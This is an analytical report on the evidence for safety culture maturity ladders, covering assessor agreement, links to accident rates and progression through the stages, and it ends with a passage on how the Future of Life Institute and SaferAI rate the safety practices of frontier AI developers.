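NEN requires two auditors, with the aim of getting a balanced and objective opinion. The two reach their judgment together, so their agreement doesn't show whether a different pair would have chosen the same step. They also start from the company's self-assessment, which may influence what they expect to find. NEN's observers attend every new auditor's first audit and return at least once every four years. An observer can notice a careless interview, but cannot tell whether another team would have awarded 6,280 points or 6,200.

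In a direct test, two teams would assess each of, say, 50 organisations within the same few weeks, so that the culture had little time to change. Each team would choose its own interviewees and sites. Neither would see the other's results, the organisation's self-assessment or its accident record. The organisations' safety cultures should range from very poor to very good, because teams that see only middling organisations could agree by always choosing the middle stage.

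The researchers would then need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose each team places 20 per cent of the organisations at reactive, 60 per cent at calculative and 20 per cent at proactive. Two teams that assigned these stages at random would agree 44 per cent of the time (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04). If the real teams agree on 35 of the 50 organisations, or 70 per cent, a statistic called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

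kappa = (0.70 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Curti and colleagues got a kappa of 0.62 when they screened abstracts for their review. The same check on the ladders would be far more expensive, because visiting a company takes days and reading an abstract takes minutes, but clients already pay for decisions that depend on the result. If two teams agreed on 70 per cent of organisations, the second team would change the stage of three in ten. That might be acceptable for a workshop that uses the stages to start a discussion, as in Manchester, but it is a poor basis for excluding a bidder.

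The researchers should also record how far apart the teams' ratings were, since confusing calculative with proactive matters less than confusing reactive with generative. If the teams agreed well, the stages would be reliable, and researchers could then test whether they predict accidents. If the teams agreed on most dimensions but not on the overall stage, the problem would probably be the rule for combining scores, which is easy to change.

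NEN could start more cheaply by asking its two auditors to write down their scores separately before discussing them. Both would have heard mostly the same interviews, so this would test only whether they judge the same evidence alike. Poor agreement would be enough to show that the certificates need work, while good agreement would justify paying for the second team.

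## Do organisations at higher stages have fewer accidents?

A client who rejects a bidder for being at a low stage assumes that companies at higher stages have fewer accidents. Researchers have rarely tested this by comparing stages with accident records, and have much more often surveyed safety climate. But a link between climate and accidents would not show that the stages matter.

### A squadron and a light post

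*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares a culture survey of a Royal Netherlands Air Force helicopter squadron with an accident report on the same squadron.

In September 2013, 31 of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members completed the survey. For each of 28 questions, they read five descriptions in random order, one for each stage of the Hudson–Parker ladder, and chose the one closest to life in the squadron. The researchers used the most common answer to each question.

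In October a crew returning from a training mission decided that the parking place a ground marshaller had given them was too small and chose another. The marshaller left in irritation, and the crew carried on without help. The co-pilot saw a light post but thought it was far enough away and didn't mention it. The rotor blades struck the post during a 270-degree turn.

The researchers took no part in the official investigation. They matched 36 of its findings to seven of the survey's topics and assigned each finding a stage.

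| Topic | Most common survey answers | Findings in the accident report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules | Generative, proactive | 6 calculative |
| Freedom to use one's judgement | Mostly generative | 8 generative, 1 proactive |
| Balance of mission and safety | Mostly generative | 2 calculative, 1 reactive |
| Openness | Mostly generative | 1 proactive, 1 calculative, 1 pathological |
| Awareness of one's limits | Mostly proactive | 9 pathological, 2 generative |
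| Learning lessons | Pathological, proactive | 1 reactive |
| Views on what causes accidents | Mostly generative | 2 calculative, 1 reactive |

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest that crews may see their own work too favourably. They add that surveys cover how people create safety, while investigators look for what went wrong. They call the prediction "inverse" because some traits that count as mature in the survey, such as freedom to use one's judgement, appeared among the causes of the accident.

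The title claims more than the study can show. An inverse relationship would mean that higher-rated squadrons have more accidents, and the study covered only one squadron. A single accident is also weak evidence that the survey was wrong. If a mature squadron has a 5 per cent chance of an accident each year and an immature one has a 10 per cent chance, someone who was 75 per cent sure that this squadron was mature should still be 60 per cent sure after the accident.

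Some of the matching is doubtful too. Four of the six findings on breaking rules only state what the rules require, so they are not evidence of how the crew regarded those rules. The "pathological" findings include the marshaller's irritation and the fact that human attention is limited. The report also describes only one crew on one day, and the crew members may not have answered the survey.

The survey did show one real weakness. When asked what happens after someone writes a safety report, 39 per cent of respondents said nothing changes, which was the most common answer. Three years earlier, another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing.

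The study's most useful observation is that crews at both the lowest and highest stages may break rules. Pathological crews do it to complete the mission, and generative crews do it because others trust them to judge when a rule is unsafe. An observer who saw only the rule-breaking could not tell which kind of crew it was, and after an accident even good judgement may look like carelessness.

Like Antonsen's comparison on the Snorre Alpha platform, the study shows that a favourable survey does not rule out an accident. It provides little evidence about whether accidents are less common at higher stages.

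### Four gold mines

*Examining the relationship between safety culture maturity and safety performance* (Stemn, Bofinger and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite at four large gold mines in Ghana. The 828 employees surveyed rated their mine on 13 elements, each with five stages. Mines with lower incidence rates consistently had higher maturity scores, and most elements had a strong negative correlation with the incidence rate.

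This study is more relevant than the squadron study to whether maturity is linked to accidents because it compares several workplaces, though only four. If maturity had nothing to do with accidents, the four mines would still fall in exactly the expected order one time in 24. The agreement across the 13 elements is weaker evidence than 13 independent ratings would be, because the same employees rated them all. These employees probably also knew whether their mine had a bad accident record, which may have influenced their ratings.

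Two studies of Australian coal mines support a broader link between culture and safety, although neither tests the five stages. *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast* describes five mines owned by one company that had the same safety strategy and management tools but very different safety results, so written systems alone cannot explain the results. In *A Cluster of Mistrust*, Gunningham and Sinclair examined ten mines at three companies and linked mistrust between managers and workers to poor safety performance. Trust is also central to Hudson's account of the ladder. But mines also differ in geology and equipment, and ten mines are too few to reliably separate the effects of these differences from those of culture.

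DuPont has data on far more sites, but has not published the size of the correlation it reports. The software studies had better data, but counted defects rather than injuries. The direct evidence therefore slightly favours the claim that organisations at higher stages have fewer accidents, but a single good study could overturn that conclusion.

### What climate surveys predict

Safety climate has been studied much more than safety culture maturity, but most of the studies rely on employees' reports of their own accidents. This can produce a correlation between climate and accidents even when the two are unrelated. An employee who dislikes the company may give it a low score and also remember more near misses than a contented colleague would.

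In *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct*, Cooper (2016) looked for studies that related safety climate to recorded safety outcomes. Only 12 of the 141 climate studies covered by earlier reviews had tried to do this. Cooper concluded that the relationship was weak and inconsistent.

Several of the results that Cooper cites explain why:

- **Past accidents.** A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke, which pooled the results of many studies, found a negligible relationship between climate and past incidents. Agreeableness, a personality trait, had a stronger relationship with incidents than climate did.
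- **Direction of effect.** A 2010 meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. Low injury rates may have raised DuPont's survey scores in the same way.
- **Type of work.** Smith and colleagues surveyed 41,608 people in 19 industries. Climate was related to injury rates until the researchers allowed for how dangerous each industry was, and then the relationship disappeared.
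- **Later accidents.** Payne and colleagues found a stronger relationship with incidents about five months after the survey. But Dyreborg and Mikkelsen found that the enterprises with the highest scores went on to have more accidents than the others.

Dyreborg and Mikkelsen's result is better evidence of an inverse relationship than the squadron study because it compares enterprises. However, it concerns safety climate rather than maturity stages, and enterprises with a good climate may simply have recorded more of their accidents.

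Cooper discounts Payne's result, arguing that managers probably fixed the problems the survey revealed and that these fixes, not the climate, reduced incidents. That is possible, but the fixes would tend to help the companies with the worst scores most, since they had the most to fix. This would weaken the relationship between a good climate and fewer incidents rather than create it.

Other studies are just as mixed. Tucker (2016) analysed surveys of nearly 13,000 people at 145 organisations in Saskatchewan and found moderate to strong evidence that committed leaders improve safety climate and outcomes. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a chief executive may look more committed when there are few accidents.

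Chen and Jin's *A Case Study of Safety Performance Variations* found no correlation between safety climate and incidence rates across six branches of an American building contractor. The branches' rates ranged from 2.46 to 4.07 recordable accidents per 200,000 hours. This null result carries little weight, because with six branches a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the workers were surveyed about a year after the period covered by the accident counts.

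Cooper thinks companies should put at least 80 per cent of their effort into management systems and behaviour, which he says have strong and consistent relationships with safety outcomes. Some of his evidence would not pass a strict test either, including Chevron's own figures from 2004 to 2011 and a comparison of shipping incidents before and after new international rules. Other things may have changed in those years. Cooper also helped pioneer behavioural safety programmes in Britain, and a safety consultancy published the review. His conclusion about climate is more secure because it rests mainly on other people's studies.

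If safety climate predicts accidents poorly, a maturity stage based on a staff survey probably will too. The climate research is less relevant to stages that assessors assign after watching people work.

### When more reports mean fewer incidents

Most of these studies count incidents that somebody chose to report, so a better culture can make a company's record look worse.

Suppose 100 incidents occur at a plant in a year and workers report 20 per cent of them, so the plant records 20. The next year managers stop punishing people for mistakes, incidents fall to 80, and workers report 60 per cent of them, so the plant records 48. Recorded incidents have more than doubled, although actual incidents have fallen by 20 per cent. The record would have shown an improvement only if workers had reported fewer than 25 per cent of the second year's incidents.

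Surveys suggest that underreporting is common enough to affect comparisons between stages. AusIMM's *Sentis latest industry report into the state of safety culture in mining* gives underreporting rates from 13 per cent among workers aged 60 and over to 32 per cent among those in their fifties. Sentis is a safety consultancy with its own maturity model. According to AusIMM's *The state of safety culture*, workers at the model's lower stages cover up incidents and errors. If they do, recorded incidents would understate the advantage of the higher stages, and a study that found no difference between stages could have missed a real one.

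Reporting can also exaggerate the advantage of organisations at higher stages, as it may have done in DuPont's data. Researchers therefore can't correct for reporting by assuming it always biases the results in the same direction.

Serious injuries are harder to hide than near misses because a colleague will usually call an ambulance. Counting only serious injuries therefore reduces underreporting, but it leaves researchers with far fewer cases.

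### Too few explosions to count

For major accidents, the shortage of cases is extreme. Suppose researchers follow 50 plants at a low stage and 50 at a high stage for ten years. Assume that each low-stage plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and that a better culture halves it. The expected number of explosions is:

- low stage: 50 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.5
- high stage: 50 × 10 × 0.0005 = 0.25

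There is a 47 per cent chance that neither group would have an explosion. If one plant did explode, there is a one in three chance that it would be a high-stage plant. The researchers would need to see nearly 70 explosions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At these rates, they would have to follow 1,000 plants for about 90 years.

Researchers could count small leaks instead. If leaks were 1,000 times as frequent as explosions and a better culture also halved them, following about 90 plants for one year would provide enough cases. The study would need to be larger than that, because some plants leak much more than others whatever their culture. It would also have to show that plants with fewer small leaks have a lower risk of explosion.

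### Texas City

Many companies have used personal injuries instead, because they already count them. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 showed that this measure can be badly misleading. It killed 15 people and injured about 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board.

BP set up and paid for an independent 11-member panel at the board's urging. Former US secretary of state James Baker led the panel, and its members included Nancy Leveson, the critic of Hollnagel's account of Safety-I. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) began its report, "Process safety accidents can be prevented."

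The panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety and had greatly reduced injuries. But it concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety ..." (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). Managers took the drop in injuries from falls and similar accidents as evidence that the refineries were unlikely to explode.

The panel found material deficiencies in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, although only one had exploded. The other four would have seemed safe if judged by their major accidents. The injury rate did not reveal the problem either, so investigators had to look at how the refineries worked.

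DuPont's La Porte plant also combined a good personal safety record with weak process safety. Cooper adds that staff on the Deepwater Horizon saw the results of a favourable climate survey a month before the rig exploded. These cases show that personal safety can be good while process safety is weak, but not how often this happens, because nobody writes accident reports about sites that have few injuries and no explosions.

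There is also some reason to expect personal and process safety to improve together. Cooper compared the common causes of process accidents with those of serious injuries and found them very similar, including poor planning, poor communication and inadequate training. But these categories are broad enough to fit almost any accident. A supervisor who carefully plans every job on a ladder may know nothing about the pressure in a tank. Researchers should therefore test separately, for each kind of safety, whether organisations at higher stages have fewer accidents.

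### A study that could settle it

There is little evidence, partly because few people have tried to collect it. Steijn and colleagues note that a large 2022 review of safety interventions included no studies of safety culture because none met its standards, even though the review accepted controlled before-and-after comparisons as well as randomised trials.

A good study could start with about 200 chemical plants that use similar processes. Two teams would independently assign each plant a stage, because there is no evidence that different assessors reach the same result with the existing tools. Neither team would see the plants' accident records. The researchers would then set the ratings aside and track accidents at the plants for three years. They would also record each plant's earlier accidents, the age of its equipment and the hazards of its processes, so that they could compare similar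 plants.

With 200 plants, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2 between stage and accidents. If only half the variation in the ratings reflected real differences between plants, a measured correlation of −0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.28. A much weaker relationship would be of little use to a client choosing between bidders.

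The outcomes should not depend on anyone's willingness to report:

- **Control system data.** Researchers could download how often relief valves opened, automatic shutdowns occurred and gas levels rose above a fixed limit. They should use the raw readings, since a plant can set its alarms too high.
- **Equipment tests.** Outside engineers could test a random sample of emergency valves and alarms at each plant and count how many failed.
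- **Hospital records.** Researchers could match admissions for serious injuries to employers, with patients' names removed. This would catch many injuries that never reached a company's accident book.

The first two would measure process safety and the third mainly personal safety. The researchers should also check whether a plant's stage predicts these outcomes better than last year's accidents or a short climate survey does. If it doesn't, clients could use one of those cheaper measures instead.

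Even if plants at higher stages clearly had fewer accidents, that would not prove that raising a plant's stage makes it safer. To test that, a company could start a culture programme at a random half of its plants two years before the rest. If the first group rose a stage but its emergency valves failed as often as before and as many of its workers went to hospital, the higher stage would not have made those plants safer.

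## Do organisations move up the stages in order?

In 2006 Andrew Hale wrote that researchers knew "little or nothing" about whether or how a company could move to a higher stage. Hale added that nobody had settled whether all companies should aim to become generative or whether it would be enough for most to become calculative. Goncalves Filho and Waterson quoted Hale in 2018 because they still saw a need for studies that follow companies over time.

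The progression claim combines three ideas: organisations can move up the stages, they pass through every stage on the way, and they stay up. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a refinery might jump straight from reactive to proactive, then slide back two years later.

### Shell after 2007

Shell's Hearts and Minds programme was a good opportunity to test whether companies can move up the stages, since the people who designed it had also designed the stage model. In 2007 Hudson wrote that it was too early to tell whether the programme had worked, and that it should be judged in about 2010. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation since.

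The closest thing to an evaluation of Shell's Hearts and Minds programme is a slide from a lecture, *The Human Factor* (Hudson, 2014). The slide shows the question "Does Hearts and Minds work?" beside a chart of reportable accidents from 2003 to 2011, but the chart is for SIAEC, an aircraft maintenance company in Singapore, not Shell. Even a steep fall in one company's accident rate would not show that the company had moved up a stage, or that the programme had caused the fall. According to the same slides, the programme closed after 2005 and passed to the Energy Institute, so by 2010 Shell may have had nobody responsible for evaluating it.

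The Energy Institute's *Case Studies* describes two Shell projects that used the tools. In Singapore, around 15,000 people built a petrochemical complex with 0.6 injuries per million hours, which the institute calls a record for a Shell project of that size. On Sakhalin Island, in Russia's far east, people had often worked at height without fall protection and entered confined spaces without testing for gas. The company used the tools "among other methods" to change this.

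Both may be real successes, but the institute sells the tools, and its summaries include no comparison project and don't report the stage before and after. The Singapore project also had a new workforce, so it had no earlier stage to move up from.

Shell made other changes in those years that could explain a fall in injuries. Shell's *Personal, process and transport safety* reports a notable reduction in deaths and injuries since the company introduced a set of safety rules in 2009. Cudworth, in *How a communication initiative dramatically improved the safety record*, credits "Goal Zero", a campaign whose launch communication Cudworth led within the exploration and production business, which had 35,000 employees and 250,000 contractors. Someone looking only at Shell's injury rate in 2010 could have credited the improvement to the culture programme, the rules or the campaign.

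A control group would have helped to separate these explanations, but Hudson did not think one was feasible. The tools would have been hard to withhold, since a supervisor at a comparison site could have picked up a booklet and started. Van Kampen, Lammers and colleagues (2023), in *What works in safety*, repeat the more general view that it is almost never possible or ethical to choose at random which companies or teams receive a safety measure. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers did this with the Manchester framework in Dutch and German general practices. Even without a control group, Shell could have rated each site every year and checked whether the sites that used the tools most moved furthest.

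The institute says that hundreds of organisations have used Hearts and Minds, but use is weak evidence that a programme works. In the 1990s, for example, Hudson's group studied rule-breaking among 95 North Sea staff and turned the results into a manual. According to Hudson's slides, Shell and the rest of the industry took considerable interest in the manual, but it had "no further effect on behaviours".

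### Studies that measured a change

Other researchers have run culture programmes and measured the results, mostly in healthcare. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) reports a field experiment with 520 employees of five healthcare organisations. One group took part in a programme with activities at several levels of the organisation, and a control group did not. The groups had similar scores for safety climate and safety behaviour before the programme, but the programme group scored significantly higher on both afterwards.

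Within the programme group, scores were higher among employees who had seen their work procedures improve and whose supervisors supported the programme. This may mean that programmes work better when they change the work itself, but contented employees may also be quicker to notice improvements.

This is good evidence that a programme can improve safety climate, but the researchers did not measure stages. A higher climate score might mean that an organisation had moved from reactive to calculative, or that it was already calculative and its staff had come to like its systems more.

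*Longitudinal evaluation of a programme for safety culture change* (Dickens, Salamonson and colleagues, 2021) reports a less encouraging result. After serious failings in the physical care of patients, a mental health service required its nurses to attend a two-part culture programme. The researchers surveyed 137 nurses before the programme and 104 after it, without a control group. Safety culture scores and knowledge did not change, and the nurses reported behaving slightly less safely than before. The culture became a little less like a family and a little more improvised, but this change does not clearly correspond to a move between maturity stages.

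The study could have missed a small improvement. With samples of this size, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of a little over a third of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The programme was compulsory, which fits Hudson's warning about "push", but one study cannot show that compulsion was the problem. The study also used scores rather than stages.

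The Dutch and German trials used the five stages as a tool for discussion. They found more incident reports, but a practice can report more incidents without moving up a stage. The best-documented case of an organisation moving up is still the software organisation that Harter and colleagues studied. Organisations can therefore progress through stages defined by processes, but it is much less certain that they can progress through stages defined by attitudes and trust.

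The 2022 review of safety interventions does little to settle this, because it had to cover safety climate and safety norms instead of culture. As Steijn and colleagues summarise it, companies may be able to improve their safety climate through leadership programmes, goal setting and feedback on performance. But there were few well-conducted studies, and it was not clear how these measures were supposed to reduce injuries.

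### Why companies rarely find out

Most companies change too many things at once to learn the effect of any one change. Van Kampen and colleagues asked 297 Dutch safety practitioners which of 48 kinds of safety measure their companies used, from risk assessments to safety days. On average, the companies used 32. If injuries fall at a company with a culture programme and 31 other measures, nobody can tell which of them caused the drop.

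Many companies also have too few accidents to learn from. Of the practitioners surveyed, 22 per cent worked at companies with less than one lost-time injury per million working hours. With 500 full-time workers, such a company would expect less than one of these injuries a year. If a programme halved the rate, it would take many years to detect the change.

Companies do not seem to choose safety measures mainly on evidence. Legal requirements and use by other organisations were prominent among the reasons practitioners gave. Fifty-six per cent of the practitioners put safety training for employees among their three most effective measures. Hale told The Psychologist about an early paper on whether safety training was worthwhile. Its conclusion was that nobody really knew, because so few people had evaluated it. The practitioners may be right about training, but only about 12 per cent of those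 invited answered the survey, and all of them were judging measures their own companies had chosen.

Consultants see many companies try to change, so they could collect better evidence. But the Dutch consultants Steijn and colleagues interviewed in 2019 relied mainly on their own impressions and on whether the client thought the change was an improvement. A client who has just spent a year and a large budget on a programme will probably say it was. Most of those interviewed also expected a culture to change when people had a new insight, sometimes a sudden one. A consultant can see that happen in a workshop, but would have to come back months later to find out whether anyone worked differently.

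The scientists could not always do better evaluations, because companies that want to improve their culture often leave little room for one in the project. Steijn and colleagues recommend that consultants and scientists design programmes together and include the evaluation from the start. This is sensible, but someone has to pay for the evaluation, and a company gains little from learning that its money was wasted. A large client such as ProRail, which relies on the ratings of many contractors, would have more reason to pay.

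### Does a company need the lower stages first?

Hudson argues that organisations can't skip stages because at each one they learn skills they need for the next. If so, a company with a proactive trait should also have the calculative and reactive ones. The psychologist Louis Guttman devised a test for this kind of pattern in the 1940s, originally for attitude surveys.

Suppose researchers visit ten companies and check each for four traits, one from each stage above pathological. These results are invented.

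| Number of companies | Investigates accidents (reactive) | Assesses risks formally (calculative) | Fixes hazards before anyone is hurt (proactive) | Workers write the procedures (generative) | Answers that break the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
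| 1 | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

The ten companies give 40 answers. Six of these would have to change for every company to fit the expected order, so the fit is:

1 − 6 ÷ 40 = 0.85

Researchers customarily require at least 0.90, so these companies would fail the test. The result is also weaker evidence for stages than it seems, because nine of the ten companies investigate accidents and eight do not let workers write the procedures, and anyone could predict most of those answers without a theory of stages. Someone who guessed the more common answer for each trait would be right 29 times out of 40, a score of 0.725.

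A different order might also fit better. If formal risk assessment came last instead of second, only four answers would break the pattern and the fit would rise to 0.90. That would suggest these companies learn to fix hazards before they learn to write formal assessments. But four traits can be arranged in 24 ways, and the best of the 24 will fit well partly by luck, so the researchers would have to test the new order on other companies.

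Researchers should also test for traits that a company ought to keep as it advances, such as the ability to tell a serious hazard from a trivial one. In the talk published by the CAUL OER Collective, Hudson compares a calculative company to a caterpillar, which has to dissolve before it can become a butterfly. To become proactive, the company must re-examine everything that worked before and, for example, give managers and workers the knowledge that head office had collected. If companies discard some calculative habits as they advance, a proactive company without those habits is not evidence against the ladder. Researchers should choose the traits before seeing the results, because otherwise a defender of the ladder could explain away any missing trait as one that the company had outgrown.

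Researchers can't test some maturity models in this way, including Tampere University's questionnaire and the Capability Maturity Model. The order of the stages is built into these models' scoring rules, so no company can appear to have skipped one.

Researchers do not seem to have run Guttman's test on the Hudson–Parker ladder. If Hudson's claim is true, the data should fit well, but a good fit would not prove the claim, since a company could have adopted calculative and proactive practices together. To see the order directly, researchers would have to visit the same companies every year. If they visited only every five years, a company could pass through a stage between visits and seem to have skipped it.

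One study gives reason to doubt that there is a single route. Roberts, Kelsey and colleagues (2012), in *Health and safety maturity in project business cultures*, examined seven project-based businesses. Their cultures and safety practices varied widely, and safety was not the top priority at any of them. Those that performed well had safety practices that suited their existing culture, and had not achieved that performance by pursuing a "safety culture".

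If this is right, a company might do better by improving safety in its own way than by trying to resemble the next stage. But seven case studies are too few to support that conclusion firmly, and researchers who know that a business performs well may be more inclined to judge its practices a good fit. The result is also partly consistent with Hudson's argument that generative organisations arrange themselves around their own work and do not look alike.

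Whether organisations move up in order is especially hard to test for the last stage, the generative one. Hudson refers to the "very few" generative organisations he has seen or heard about. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, remarks that whether anyone can reach the last stage depends mainly on what the researcher believes. With so few agreed cases, nobody can say much about how generative organisations got there.

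### NASA between two accidents

The ladder allows for organisations to move down as well as up, but it gives no estimate of how long an improvement is likely to last. Hudson's talk gives some reasons to expect trouble. Senior managers get impatient or change jobs before the results appear, and some lose their nerve and withdraw permission to try new things. If each of the four moves from pathological to generative took at least the two years Hudson allows for changing habits, the whole climb would take at least eight years, and few managers stay in one post that long.

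NASA's space shuttle programme is probably the best-known example of a possible relapse. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather, and engineers had warned about the seals the night before. NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office. It then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle.

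In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers decided they did not need them. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA managers had grown used to damaged seals in much the same way before the Challenger accident.

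NASA appears to have moved up the ladder after a disaster and slid back during a long run of success. It had also cut the shuttle programme's budget and workforce in the 1990s, and it was under pressure to keep to its schedule for building the International Space Station. Rasmussen blamed drift on these kinds of pressure.

NASA may never have moved far up the stages after the Challenger accident. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the new safety office lacked the independence that the Challenger inquiry had called for. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Nobody rated NASA's safety culture on the same scale in, say, 1985, 1990 and 2002, so it is hard to tell whether it improved and then relapsed or improved mostly on paper.

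The 87 successful flights are inconclusive. If each flight had a one in 100 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 42 per cent chance of completing all of them safely.

A company can also improve in one place but not in another. After the explosion at Texas City, BP developed a new safety management system that Hudson, an expert witness in the Deepwater Horizon case, considered the best in the world at the time. By Hudson's account, BP introduced it first at its own facilities in the Gulf of Mexico and decided to leave rigs it did not own, including the Deepwater Horizon, until later. Hudson believes the system would have prevented the disaster, though nobody can check that. Someone who assessed only BP's own facilities in early 2010 could have reported real progress without learning anything about the rig.

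NEN, which runs the Dutch certification scheme, could find out how often companies drop to a lower step, since it should have records of many companies at several points in time. Researchers could count how many rose a step, stayed where they were, fell or left the scheme. They would need to follow up those that left, because a company that expects to lose its step may not apply again. The records would be less useful for testing whether companies skip stages. A contractor whose client requires step 3 has no reason to pay for a certificate at step 2 first, even if its culture passed through that stage.

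## Existing ratings of AI developers

A Dutch contractor can get a certificate stating its step on the ladder, but frontier AI developers have nothing similar. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses staff interviews or surveys to place a named AI company on the Hudson–Parker ladder, classify it as one of Westrum's three types, or rate it as a high-reliability organisation. An Alignment Forum discussion, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, includes a summary of lessons from research on high-reliability organisations, such as anticipating and tracking failures, and a warning that some of these lessons may not suit an AI research lab.

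Outsiders have graded AI companies on their safety practices. The two most detailed ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. Neither rating assigns companies a stage of safety culture maturity, although both include some criteria on culture.

### The AI Safety Index

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

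- **Risk assessment (6 indicators).** How the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders can test them too.
- **Current harms (9).** How models score on safety benchmarks, and the company's record on incidents, privacy and military use.
- **Safety frameworks (4).** What the company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks contains.
- **Existential safety (4).** Whether the company has a strategy for controlling much more capable AI, and what safety research it does.
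- **Governance and accountability (4).** The company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing (10).** What the company discloses, and how it behaves towards regulators.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. The survey went to the companies, not to individual employees, and five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

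| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) | Governance grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

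The small changes mean little. OpenAI's score fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one sentence in the results still gives it a C+. If four reviewers had graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one reviewer had raised one grade from C to B-. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for such a change to explain.

The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. Publishing the grades without names would let researchers measure this.

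The Index has also changed over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies in its summer edition and eight in its winter edition. Anthropic came first with a C+ in both, as it did in 2026. For 2026 the institute added Mistral, one new reviewer, and indicators on safety incidents and military use. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey. Its fall from D to F may therefore reflect worse conduct, less information or a harder test, and the overall grade doesn't show how much each contributed.

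### How the Index judges culture

One of the Index's indicators, on "reporting culture", covers whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns. As good evidence, the Future of Life Institute looks for an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", no credible cases of retaliation in the past two years, and leaders who praise internal critics.

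This is close to what an assessor using the ladder would want to know. But the institute gave its reviewers no such survey for any of the nine companies. The evidence it gave them consists mainly of lawsuits, press reports, resignations and public statements. It includes Anthropic's 2024 promise to stop using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and an arbitration ruling that bars a former Meta director from promoting a critical memoir.

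Public disputes are evidence about how a company treats critics, but their absence is hard to interpret. The institute found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the clean record. A company may have no leaks because managers fix problems promptly or because everyone is too frightened to talk. Larger companies also attract more journalists and employ more people who might sue.

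The institute scores whistleblowing policies separately, giving each company 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company exceeds 1.0. Reviewers marked Meta down for suppressing dissent in practice, despite its reasonable policy. All nine companies score zero for measuring whether their reporting system works, for example by tracking whistleblowers' satisfaction with it. A zero can mean only that the institute found no information.

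### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI first rated AI companies in 2024, scoring them out of 5. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* labels only scores above 4 "strong", and no company came close to that. *Time* reported the results in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). By July 2025, SaferAI was using 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

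SaferAI sets out its current method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers 12 companies. A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI's researchers compare each framework with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give each practice one of seven scores, including 0 per cent if the framework doesn't mention it, 50 per cent if the framework covers it moderately well and 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

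SaferAI weights each criterion by how important it judges it to be. It groups the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic, for example, scores 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent on these dimensions, which gives an overall score of 34 per cent.

That is the highest score. OpenAI has 33 per cent, the Emirati company G42 has 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median is 18, and Cohere is last with 8. Most companies could score much higher by copying one another, since a company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent. These scores are dated. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the February 2026 version, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and SaferAI updated its online ratings in July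 2026.

Culture is a small part of the total. It is one of six topics within governance, so if those topics counted equally, it would make up about 4 per cent of the overall score. It has three criteria:

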